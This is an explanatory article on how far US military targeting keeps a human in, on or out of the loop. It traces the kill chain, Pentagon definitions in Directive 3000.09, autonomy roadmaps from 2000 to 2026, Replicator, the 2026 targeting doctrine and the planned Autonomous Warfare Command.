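# Human in the loop, human on the loop and full automation in US military targeting

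## Where a human can stand in a military strike

Military targeting is the process of deciding what to attack, choosing a weapon and carrying out the attack. In the United States, people have traditionally made the central decision, using machines to help them see and hit targets. Since about 2000, the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) has planned for machines to take over more of the decision-making, and three phrases are commonly used to describe how much. With a human in the loop, a machine may find or propose a target, but a person must approve that target before the weapon is used. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, or full automation, the machine selects and engages targets once someone has activated it, and no person is able, or expected,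 to intervene.

Selecting a target means deciding which particular truck, ship or person to attack, and engaging it means carrying out the attack. A guided bomb that steers itself onto a bridge handles part of the engagement. A weapon that flies out, finds several bridges and attacks one of them also selects the target, and most of the debate is about selection.

### The kill chain

US forces divide an attack into six steps, which together they call the kill chain. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the US Army War College, list them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual on joint targeting, covers the same sequence. In plain terms:

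1. Find: a satellite, drone, radar or patrol picks up something that might be a target.
2. Fix: analysts or software work out what it is and exactly where it is.
3. Track: a sensor keeps it in view, because many targets move.
4. Target: a staff decides whether to attack and with what, checks who else is nearby, and obtains approval.
5. Engage: a crew or a machine releases the weapon.
6. Assess: someone looks at the result and decides whether to attack again.

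The fourth step requires most of the judgment, and Lowrance and colleagues split it further. Someone has to match the target with an effect, such as destroying or merely disrupting it, and with the best-placed weapon, then check that the shot will not hit friendly troops, aircraft or civilians. An officer then has to validate and authorise the attack. Under the War College proposal, AI would do or speed up much of the work before the authorisation, but people would still authorise the attack.

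The law of war also matters most here. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The duty to take precautions in attack requires a force to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that proves unlawful.

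The time people have for these steps varies widely. In deliberate targeting, a staff plans the attack, usually 24 to 96 hours ahead, and assigns aircraft or missiles to it. This suits fixed targets such as bridges and fuel depots. Dynamic targeting happens during operations, against targets that nobody planned for or that a sensor has only just detected, and the staff has to complete the same steps in whatever time is available. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* introduced the terms "deliberate" and "dynamic" to replace "planned" and "immediate", which the January 2002 edition used.

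A mobile target tends to shift from the deliberate list to the dynamic one, because it has probably moved since anyone last saw it. Lowrance and colleagues expect this to happen often in a war against a large modern army, where they foresee thousands of targets a day. In the counterinsurgency campaigns of the previous two decades, developing a single target could take weeks or months. Much of the US Army's interest in automated targeting comes from that difference in pace.

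### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off and reads the temperature again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action alters the next reading. Some systems need a person at one point in the loop, to read a dial and turn a valve. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA. Pedelty sorted control systems into closed loops "without a human in the loop" and systems with one. In this original sense, a human in the loop is a working part that the system needs to close the loop.

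For soldiers, "loop" also suggests the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed from his thinking about air combat. In Boyd's loop, a fighter takes in the situation, makes sense of it, chooses what to do, acts, and starts again, preferably faster than the opponent. For Boyd, a slow decision can lose the fight, whereas an engineer can let a loop run at whatever speed its human part can manage.

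The standard wording for the three categories comes from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can pick targets and use force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions", and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction". DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, still used the report's definitions of all three fourteen years later.

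Human Rights Watch used the term "fully autonomous weapon" both for weapons with the human out of the loop and for weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the person is effectively absent.

The difference between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop is what the machine does if the human doesn't respond. Cowen and Williams (2021), who work for a defence contractor, use two terms that fit this difference well in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*. Under "management by consent", the machine waits for the human's approval. Under "management by exception", it goes ahead unless the human objects.

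### A launcher on a road

Suppose a drone films a road behind enemy lines, and recognition software flags an eight-wheeled truck parked under trees as a probable missile launcher. It could also be a mobile crane. A few minutes later, a bus pulls up beside it.

With a human in the loop, the flag goes to an analyst, who looks at the picture and can reject the detection (find). Other sensors help establish what the truck is and where it is, and the staff can ask for another angle or drop the matter if the picture is poor (fix). Software may keep the camera on the truck, but a person watching sees the bus arrive and can warn the officer in charge (track). The software may then propose a missile and estimate the blast area. The officer can refuse, wait for the bus to leave or pick a smaller weapon, and if the officer does nothing, the crew does not fire (target). If the officer approves, a crew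 fires (engage). The crew can steer some missiles away in flight but cannot recall an artillery shell. Afterwards, analysts study the wreck, and the officer decides whether to fire again (assess).

With a human on the loop, the recognition software runs on an armed drone. A commander has activated the drone and given it a stretch of road and a description of the launchers it is to attack. The drone finds, fixes and tracks the truck while an operator watches on a screen. The operator can reject the identification at any of these steps but does not have to confirm it. At the target step the machine selects the truck, which the officer did in the previous arrangement, and then engages unless the operator stops it. The operator can abort if they notice the bus in time, but if they are busy with another drone, the attack goes ahead. After the strike the operator can call the drone home before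 it goes on to another vehicle.

With the human out of the loop, the same drone flies with no link to an operator, or with nobody assigned to watch it. People can prevent an unwanted attack only before they activate the drone. They can keep it on the ground, exclude the village from the search area, limit the hours of flight or narrow the description of a launcher. Once activated, the drone carries out the find, fix, track, target and engage steps alone, and nobody learns about the bus before the attack. The attack goes ahead unless the programmers gave the drone a way to recognise a bus and break off. Afterwards, people may assess the result with another sensor and ground the next drone.

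The supervised drone and the unsupervised one can have the same hardware. If the enemy jams the supervised drone's radio link, its operator can no longer stop it, and the human is out of the loop unless the designers made the drone break off when it loses contact. In the first arrangement, an officer must approve the attack, so cutting off that officer only delays it.

### The Pentagon's own categories

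US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The definitions in the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), make no use of the loop. They turn on who selects the target. Human Rights Watch (2013) set its own vocabulary beside the Pentagon's soon after the first version appeared, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* made a similar comparison in 2026. Put together, they give roughly this:

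| Everyday term | Nearest Pentagon term | What the Pentagon's definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | The weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon can select and engage targets after activation, and an operator can step in and end the engagement |
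| Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system | The weapon can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator |

The rows do not line up as neatly as the table suggests. For the Pentagon, "autonomous weapon system" is the wider term and takes in the supervised weapons of the middle row. Both drones in the launcher example are autonomous weapons, the one with an attentive operator as much as the one with none. From the word "autonomous" in a Pentagon document, then, a reader cannot infer that nobody is watching. (The 2012 text spoke of a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so little seems to hang on it.)

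Some homing munitions fly to an area, switch on the seeker in the nose, and only then lock on to a target. No one confirms what the seeker has found, and often no one could call the missile back. The Department of Defense still classifies these "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, provided the crew uses tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets an operator has selected.

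A crew that has seen a launcher on a road can fire a missile at the spot, and the missile homes on the vehicle it detects there. This use counts as semi-autonomous. If the crew fires the same missile at a road where launchers merely tend to travel, and leaves it to find one, the missile selects its own target and the use looks autonomous. The two uses differ in what the crew knew beforehand and how carefully it planned, so inspecting the missile would not distinguish them. The semi-autonomous shot may be no safer than the autonomous one for a bus that arrives while the missile is in the air.

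Operators may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. A particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla qualifies, but a class of targets or a model of tank does not, so an order to attack any launcher of a given make falls outside the semi-autonomous category. The text gives little guidance on cases in between. *Just Security* describes one in which aerial reconnaissance spots a tank formation and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it twenty minutes later, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because a person selected the group but a machine would be deciding which tanks had been in it.

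The definitions are also inconsistent about whether capability or intention counts. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. Many systems fit both definitions. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each potential target. The drone could apparently operate as an autonomous weapon, but its users operate it as a semi-autonomous one. Rules on design and approval have to cover what a weapon can do, even though people near the target are affected only by how it is used.

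The Directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most because it appears to leave out decision-support systems, meaning software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people but does not release weapons itself. The analyst's recognition software in the launcher example would be one. A human may be in, on or outside the loop of such software, but the Pentagon's three categories do not distinguish between these positions.

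These definitions may change soon. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

### More than one loop

Some military writers would drop the term "loop" altogether. DiNapoli argues that where a person stands depends on where the speaker draws the loop, a point he takes from Joseph Chapa, a Pentagon official. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. A driver who switches the system on, steers and switches it off is in the loop if the process in question is driving, but the same driver is on the loop if the process is keeping distance, which the driver only monitors.

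Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said in 2022 that the pilot of a crewed jet would be "calling plays" for a formation of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen. One might say that a pilot who calls a play and leaves the aircraft to carry it out is on the loop. But DiNapoli reports that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be outside the loop, which would put this pilot outside it.

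The launcher example contains at least four loops. Engineers decide what the recognition software treats as a launcher and test the software. Planners choose the stretch of road, the hours and the type of target. A crew or commander launches the drone. Finally, a person or the drone selects a particular truck and attacks it. In the fully automated case, people take part in the first three loops but not the fourth, so an official could truthfully say the drone has humans in the loop when referring to those three.

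A human can also be in the engagement loop when nobody is in the detection loop. Lowrance and colleagues worry that analysts will not keep up if satellites find thousands of candidate targets within seconds. They propose a software controller that weighs the recognition system's confidence against the commander's tolerance for risk to decide which detections can move on without an analyst's inspection. An officer still authorises every attack, but may be approving a strike on a truck that no other person has looked at.

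DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does. An officer who studies the truck for an hour and one who presses "approve" after two seconds are equally in the loop. He thinks focusing on the final decision distracts policymakers from the choices people make much earlier, in design and planning. He would replace the metaphor with a standard of meaningful human control.

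Even sources that keep these terms define them differently. Cowen and Williams define a human in the loop as a user with complete control to start or stop the automation, and a human on the loop as one who controls only its planning. By that definition, the operator with the abort button is in the loop, but Human Rights Watch would place the same person on the loop. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 uses another definition, in which "a human initiates actions" in "human in the loop" systems. The doctrine is not public, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries their account. A commander who launches an unsupervised drone would arguably be in the loop under this definition.

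The critics are right that people use the phrase loosely, but that seems more a reason to specify which loop is meant than to abandon the phrase. DiNapoli allows that loops may serve to describe a single, isolated and well-defined cycle of decision, and the engagement of one target comes close to that. For a single engagement, one can usefully ask whether a person approved the target, whether a person could have stopped the attack, or whether neither was true. Official assurances are worth reading with the same question in mind. When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which leaves open what counts as critical. The official then made a claim about the engagement itself, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

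## The US plan to hand over targeting, 2000 to 2026

Between 2000 and 2026, Congress, the Pentagon and the armed services published more than a dozen documents about how much machines should do on their own in war. Only a few came with funding. Most were forecasts, and several looked 25 years or more ahead. When one of these documents mentions "fully autonomous" systems, it helps to check whether the Pentagon was buying them, hoping for them or extrapolating from a trend.

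### A goal from Congress

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, Congress set a goal that one-third of the military's deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, would be uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to speed up work on the technology.

The act referred to "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". Congress was asking for aircraft without pilots on board, not aircraft that choose their own targets. A crew that flies a bomber from the ground is as much in the loop as a crew in the cockpit.

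The Air Force already had a more ambitious programme, the Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle, which it had started in 1999. *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle (UCAV)*, a report from the Pentagon's test office, gives the aim as an "autonomous, stealthy, unmanned strike aircraft". The Air Force was considering two types of guided bomb for it and expected it to cost less to operate than a crewed attack aircraft. The Pentagon later merged the project with a Navy one. In fiscal 2006 it moved the combined programme from DARPA, its research agency, to the two services. It then cancelled the programme and shifted about $1.8 billion of planned spending to a Navy successor. The Navy's aircraft, the X-47B, landed itself on a carrier in 2013 but never entered service.

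In 2010, the United States had no uncrewed aircraft in its deep-strike fleet. Its armed drones, the Predator and the Reaper, were slow propeller aircraft that needed skies free of enemy defences, and remote crews fired their weapons. In 2015, the Army was no closer to the goal for ground vehicles.

### Ten levels of control

The Pentagon's own long-range forecasts began a few months after the act. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) covered 25 years because its planners estimated that a technology usually took 15 years to get from a laboratory demonstration to the field, and that the resulting aircraft would then be upgraded for another 10. The planners called the roadmap "descriptive, not prescriptive", cautioned that it did not imply approved programmes, and noted that the services had not funded its conclusions.

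To forecast technology, the planners drew trend lines modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. They acknowledged that Moore's law rests on past performance and not on physics. One of their trend lines was for autonomy, which they measured on a scale of ten "autonomous control levels". In plain terms, the levels were:

1. An operator guides the aircraft remotely.
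2. The aircraft diagnoses its own faults in flight.
3. It adapts to faults and flying conditions.
4. It replans its own route.
5. It coordinates with other aircraft in a group.
6. The group changes its tactical plan.
7. The group pursues tactical goals.
8. The group shares control among its members.
9. The group pursues strategic goals.
10. Swarms operate fully autonomously.

The Pentagon kept the scale in its next roadmaps. On the charts, existing drones such as the Predator were near the bottom, the planned combat drone was around the middle, and fully autonomous swarms appeared towards the end of the period.

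The scale is an incomplete guide to targeting because none of its levels specifies who approves an attack. A drone climbs the first four levels by flying itself better and the remaining levels by working with other drones. A swarm at level 9 could choose its own formation and route and still need an officer's approval before each shot. A simple missile that switches on its seeker over a road and attacks the first truck it detects would score close to the bottom, although it selects its own target.

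The planners were too optimistic about independent drones, but they also underestimated how many simple drones the military would buy. In 2001 the Pentagon had 90 drones and planned to have 290 by 2010. In 2008 alone it bought 775, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), though more than 700 of these were Ravens, small surveillance drones that a soldier launches by hand. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had created a huge demand for aerial video, which remotely controlled drones could supply.

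New editions followed every two or three years. The Department of Defense described its roadmap for 2002 to 2027 as "a map of opportunities, not point designs", much as it had the first. The edition for 2005 to 2030 made a bolder forecast, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* summarised as "near-sentient robots" that would carry cargo, strike at long range and fight other aircraft within two decades. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon official who presented the roadmap for 2007 to 2032, was vaguer. In *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, a story from the military's news service, DVIDS, he said artificial intelligence might "one day" produce "thinking" drones for attacking air defences.

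*Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, a 2003 study from outside this series, stated the ambition most plainly. A small team at Joint Forces Command, the headquarters then responsible for developing new ways of fighting, wrote it and suggested that networked, autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield as early as 2025. Despite the study's title, the team also considered robots under supervision and robots whose independence a commander could adjust. The study had no budget for building such a force. The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command in 2011, and in 2025 autonomous robots were still far from the norm in US forces.

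### The Air Force Flight Plan

*United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) is the most detailed account of how a service might hand over targeting. The plan runs to 2047 because the Air Force will turn 100 that year. The secretary and chief of staff of the Air Force both signed it, which gave it more weight than a staff study.

The argument starts from Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. Air Force planners expected computers to shorten the loop to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047, so that a drone would simply "perceive and act". Humans would increasingly be "no longer 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. In the next sentence, the planners came close to describing full automation, writing that artificial intelligence would let systems make combat decisions within legal and policy limits "without necessarily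 requiring human input".

The planners still wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, or even each phase of one, as they set rules of engagement for their troops. People would monitor operations and could override a drone or change its level of autonomy instantly. This is hard to reconcile with a loop that takes nanoseconds, because a person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal. An operator could call off the rest of a mission or forbid further attacks, but could not stop an individual engagement at that speed.

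The Air Force divided the path into four periods:

- In fiscal 2009 and 2010, one pilot would control several drones, with a human in the loop. This would cut the crews needed for flights to and from the target area by up to 40 per cent.
- From 2010 to 2015, the Air Force would adopt standard connections and interchangeable parts, so that companies could compete to improve a drone's autonomy without redesigning the aircraft.
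- From 2015 to 2025, drones would share the sky with civil traffic and fly in formation with crewed aircraft, and software would sort through the images they collected.
- From 2025 to 2047, the Air Force would introduce automatic target engagement, along with swarms, hypersonic flight, and automated refuelling and maintenance.

Automation was meant to reduce staffing as well as increase speed. In *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, a set of briefing slides, Colonel Eric Mathewson, the officer responsible for carrying out the plan, compared drones with the cranes in a port. A conventional port needed four operators for each crane, while an automated one needed one operator for every six cranes. By his count, keeping 50 Reaper patrols in the air took 570 pilots. If each pilot controlled several aircraft, 250 would be enough, or 150 if half the patrols also ran automatically. He hoped to reach 250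 in 2012. Instead, the Air Force ran short of drone pilots, and by 2015 it was offering them bonuses to stay.

Faster engagement would have saved very little time in the wars of that period, because the delay was in the find, fix and track steps. Lieutenant General David Deptula, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Predators spent 6,000 hours finding and tracking Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al Qaeda in Iraq, and that two F-16s then needed six minutes to bomb him. The case for speed was stronger against a modern enemy with automated weapons of its own, which was the enemy the planners had in mind for later decades. Targeting was also already becoming less predictable. About 20 per cent of aircrews received new targets after take-off in the 1991 Gulf War, compared with more than 90 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

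#### The legal and ethical condition

The Air Force set conditions on the last step, authorising machines to make lethal decisions. Political and military leaders would first have to resolve whether machines should have this ability, in what circumstances commanders should use it, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits to place on the machines. The planners wanted these discussions "in the near term", so that policy would guide the technology. They singled out nuclear strike as a mission that machines might become technically able to perform before anyone had developed the safeguards.

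The Air Force also planned to keep developing crewed aircraft alongside drones, in case an enemy cut the data links or the country lacked the "political will to use autonomous strikes".

The planners also thought that automatic engagement would need software that could learn. Target recognition software in 2009 usually compared sensor readings with stored templates of known military equipment, and each added target type or change in the surroundings slowed it down.

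#### What came of it

The Air Force called the Flight Plan "actionable", but even its first actions depended on funding. The plan also assumed that industry would deliver the technology on time and that the Air Force could fit the whole plan within its budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the plan gave 2020 as the date for a more autonomous replacement for the Reaper. The Air Force cancelled that project in 2012 and still flies the Reaper with remote crews. The plan for uncrewed "loyal wingmen" survived in another form, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, whose prototypes first flew in 2025.

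The forecast for automatic target engagement is not late. Its window opened in October 2024, when fiscal 2025 began, and stays open until 2047.

### Four levels, then none

The Pentagon's next department-wide roadmap, for fiscal 2011 to 2036, replaced the ten control levels with four:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | A person makes all the decisions. The machine may report what it senses. |
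| 2. Human delegated | The machine performs functions such as engine control or holding a course after a person switches them on. |
| 3. Human supervised | Both the person and the machine can start an action, but the machine only within the tasks a person has given it. |
| 4. Fully autonomous | A person sets goals, and the machine turns them into tasks and carries them out. |

These levels match the loop terms more closely, since the third resembles a human on the loop. The fourth is a looser standard than full automation in the sense of a weapon nobody can stop, because under the Pentagon's definition a person could still step in during an emergency or change the goals, though perhaps after a long delay.

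The same roadmap was more cautious about weapons than the Air Force had been. It kept decisions on the use of force, and the choice of individual targets for lethal attack, under human control for "the foreseeable future". Two years earlier, the Air Force had been planning for a time when machines might make such decisions. The two positions were compatible, because "foreseeable" set no date, but they gave developers different guidance.

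The four levels did not last long. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board argued that levels draw designers' attention to the computer, when results depend on how the computer and its operator share the work. The division of work also changes during a mission and between the people involved, so one number cannot describe it. The board also objected to placing a fully autonomous system at the top of a scale because, in its view, people supervise every machine at some level, just as every soldier is under command.

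Suppose that, in the launcher example from the previous section, a drone flies to the road without help, tracks the truck while an operator watches, and fires only after an officer approves. It is fully autonomous in flight, human supervised in tracking and human operated in the attack. Averaging these into a "level 3 drone" would hide who decides to fire, which matters most to the people on the bus. The board suggested that designers instead divide decisions between the machine and people for each phase of the mission and each role from operator to commander, and state the trade-offs openly.

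Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued four months later, also avoided a general scale.

Later roadmaps focused less on an end goal. DVIDS's *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap* covers the 2013 edition, in which Pentagon planners mostly wanted drones, many of them bought during wartime, to become "programs of record", meaning established purchases with their own place in the budget. Live Science's *Smarter, Deadlier Drones Mapped Out in Defense Plan* describes a more ambitious proposal in the same edition, for an uncrewed "mothership" that would release swarms of loitering munitions, which circle over an area and hunt for targets before attacking. By then, the Pentagon had cancelled several earlier munitions meant to find their own targets.

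The last edition of the series, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042*, came out in 2018. Its planners organised it around four themes, including autonomy, and gave weaponization its own short chapter. According to the summary in Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018), they expected safety functions such as collision avoidance to come first, then "robotic wingmen" for piloted aircraft, and eventually near-fully autonomous systems working with people in contested areas. The roadmap did not rule out eventually letting machines make decisions on the use of force. But the planners conceded that some unforeseen technology would probably disrupt any path they laid out.

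Fiscal 2017 funding requests for uncrewed systems of all kinds came to about $4.2 billion. Much of this was for aircraft, boats and vehicles under human control, so the total is a poor measure of progress towards automatic targeting. The best-known AI effort of those years, Project Maven, used software to pick out objects in drone video and left the attack to people.

### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Having a number and a deadline made Replicator easier to judge than the roadmaps.

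*Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News that November, described the funding as uncertain and the details as vague. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control. Experts said that faster data processing and communication between machines would push people into supervisory roles, especially if the drones attacked in swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

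By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems, not thousands, according to press reports. It moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, within Special Operations Command.

Replicator was chiefly a test of whether the Pentagon could buy small drones quickly. Even a complete success would have shown less about targeting than the word "autonomous" implies. One of the first weapons the Pentagon chose for it, the Switchblade 600, is a loitering munition that flies itself to an area and sends video back to an operator, who picks the target. A force of several thousand Switchblades would still have had a human in the loop.

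Funding still grew. The fiscal 2026 budget included the Pentagon's first dedicated line for autonomy and AI systems, worth $13.4 billion, according to MeriTalk's *AI Action Plan*. Most of it was for uncrewed vehicles and their software, and only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Targeting doctrine affects attacks more directly than roadmaps do, because commanders and staffs use it to guide how they fight, while roadmaps show industry and budget planners what the Pentagon may want to buy. The Joint Staff approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, last updated in September 2024, in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg disclosed the contents in June in a report carried by NDTV.

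A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and the advances of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

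The Pentagon's assurance to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions can also be true. The official was describing the present, and the doctrine likewise treats human initiation as current practice. But the chapter is entirely about the future, and the official made no promise about that, despite the word "always."

The chapter also does not commit the military to building such weapons. "May require" is conditional, the published extracts give no date, and the military does not buy weapons through doctrine. Elsewhere, the drafters urged caution about relying on AI output without human oversight and wrote that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whichever tools they use. The new edition includes more on reducing civilian harm, and a Joint Staff spokesperson called this material and the AI chapter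 "key updates".

There had been little progress on ethics since 2009. The drafters acknowledged that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and called for unambiguous guidelines but did not supply any. Seventeen years earlier, the Air Force had wanted leaders to settle these questions "in the near term." Since then, Directive 3000.09 had created a review process for autonomous weapons.

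### One roadmap or several

The planning documents share a common direction, from remote control through supervision to machines that act by themselves. They also give much the same reasons, which are that machines react faster than people and that a few people can run many machines. The planners read one another's work. The U.S. Air Force listed the Pentagon's 2009 roadmap among its references, and Pentagon planners reviewed more than two dozen earlier documents for the roadmap's 2018 edition.

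A continuous roadmap would also need a schedule that each edition updated and someone accountable for it, and the record shows neither. The first edition, in 2001, covered the period to 2025 and the last, in 2018, the period to 2042, so the end date stayed about a quarter of a century away. The Pentagon measured autonomy on a ten-point scale, then on a four-point scale, and then stopped measuring it. None of the later roadmaps explained what became of the ten-level forecast or why the deep-strike goal had failed. When a programme ended, later editions usually dropped its date.

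| Source and year | What it foresaw | Status at the time | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal 2001 act | One-third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015 | Goal in law, with some research money | Missed both |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2001 | 290 drones by 2010 | Programmed purchases | Far exceeded, mostly with small surveillance drones |
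| Pentagon roadmaps, 2001 to 2005 | Fully autonomous swarms towards 2025 | Forecast | No public evidence that US forces have fielded any |
| Joint Forces Command, 2003 | Autonomous robots as the norm in battle, perhaps by 2025 | Forecast | Did not happen |
| U.S. Air Force, 2009 | A more autonomous replacement for the Reaper by 2020 | Planned programme | Cancelled in 2012 |
| U.S. Air Force, 2009 | Automatic target engagement between fiscal 2025 and 2047 | Forecast, conditional on law and ethics | Still open |
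| Replicator, 2023 | Several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 | Funded programme | Hundreds delivered |
| Joint targeting doctrine, 2026 | AI initiates actions while humans monitor | Doctrine, with no published date | Still open |

The table lists few fielded weapons, partly because the supervised weapons that US forces use predate these plans. Ships and air-defence units have had weapons that can engage incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s. Engineers built them for a narrow problem that people were too slow to solve, so justifying them did not require a 25-year forecast.

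On this evidence, the United States had a series of separate plans with a shared direction, which has lasted through five presidents and seems likely to continue. The plans' dates have been unreliable, so the first thing to check about a new date is whether an office has the money and authority to meet it.

### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for such an office, the Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US military operations, each for a region or a function such as special operations.

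Project Agincourt aims to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser lead the project. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, their office will write the plan for the command, recommend how to divide money among the services' autonomous systems and try out a new way of buying them. The services will keep most of the purchasing funds. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" so that it could buy equipment as well as direct forces.

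MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* covers a letter of 19 October in which West and Strasiser described the new purchasing model. The Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. Commanders in the Pacific and Europe could choose different mixes of systems. West and Strasiser promised not to declare systems ready "on paper", a more demanding standard than any of the roadmaps set, but gave no date for starting operational tests.

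The services have begun to respond. On 1 October, Adam Telle, the acting Secretary of the Army, ordered the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028. These include combat vehicles, systems for reconnaissance and target acquisition, and "autonomous fires", which covers artillery and missiles. Each service will also set up its own component of the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

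None of these announcements settles who will approve an attack. Project Agincourt covers both drones that fly themselves but wait for an officer's approval to attack and drones that select their own targets. Directive 3000.09 contains the rules for the second kind. The project could meet all its deadlines without moving any engagement from in the loop to on the loop. A command whose purpose is to spread autonomous systems may still press for that change, especially if it controls money and testing.

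In June 2026, before Hegseth's speech, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command under a four-star general in its version of the defense act for fiscal 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Section 917 of the bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. It would have less power to buy equipment than the command Hegseth described. Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, argued that it would standardise how all the services use uncrewed systems in combat.

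Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* collects objections to the Senate version that apply about as well to the Pentagon's. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute pointed out that Hegseth had wanted to cut the number of four-star generals by a fifth, and that another command would increase it. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, expected the command to duplicate other headquarters' work. Logan also predicted that it would become a "sales team" for robotic weapons. This last objection matters most for targeting, because an institution with a stake in autonomy might judge poorly when a person should keep the decision. But a single command could also set one standard for testing, where each service now has its own.

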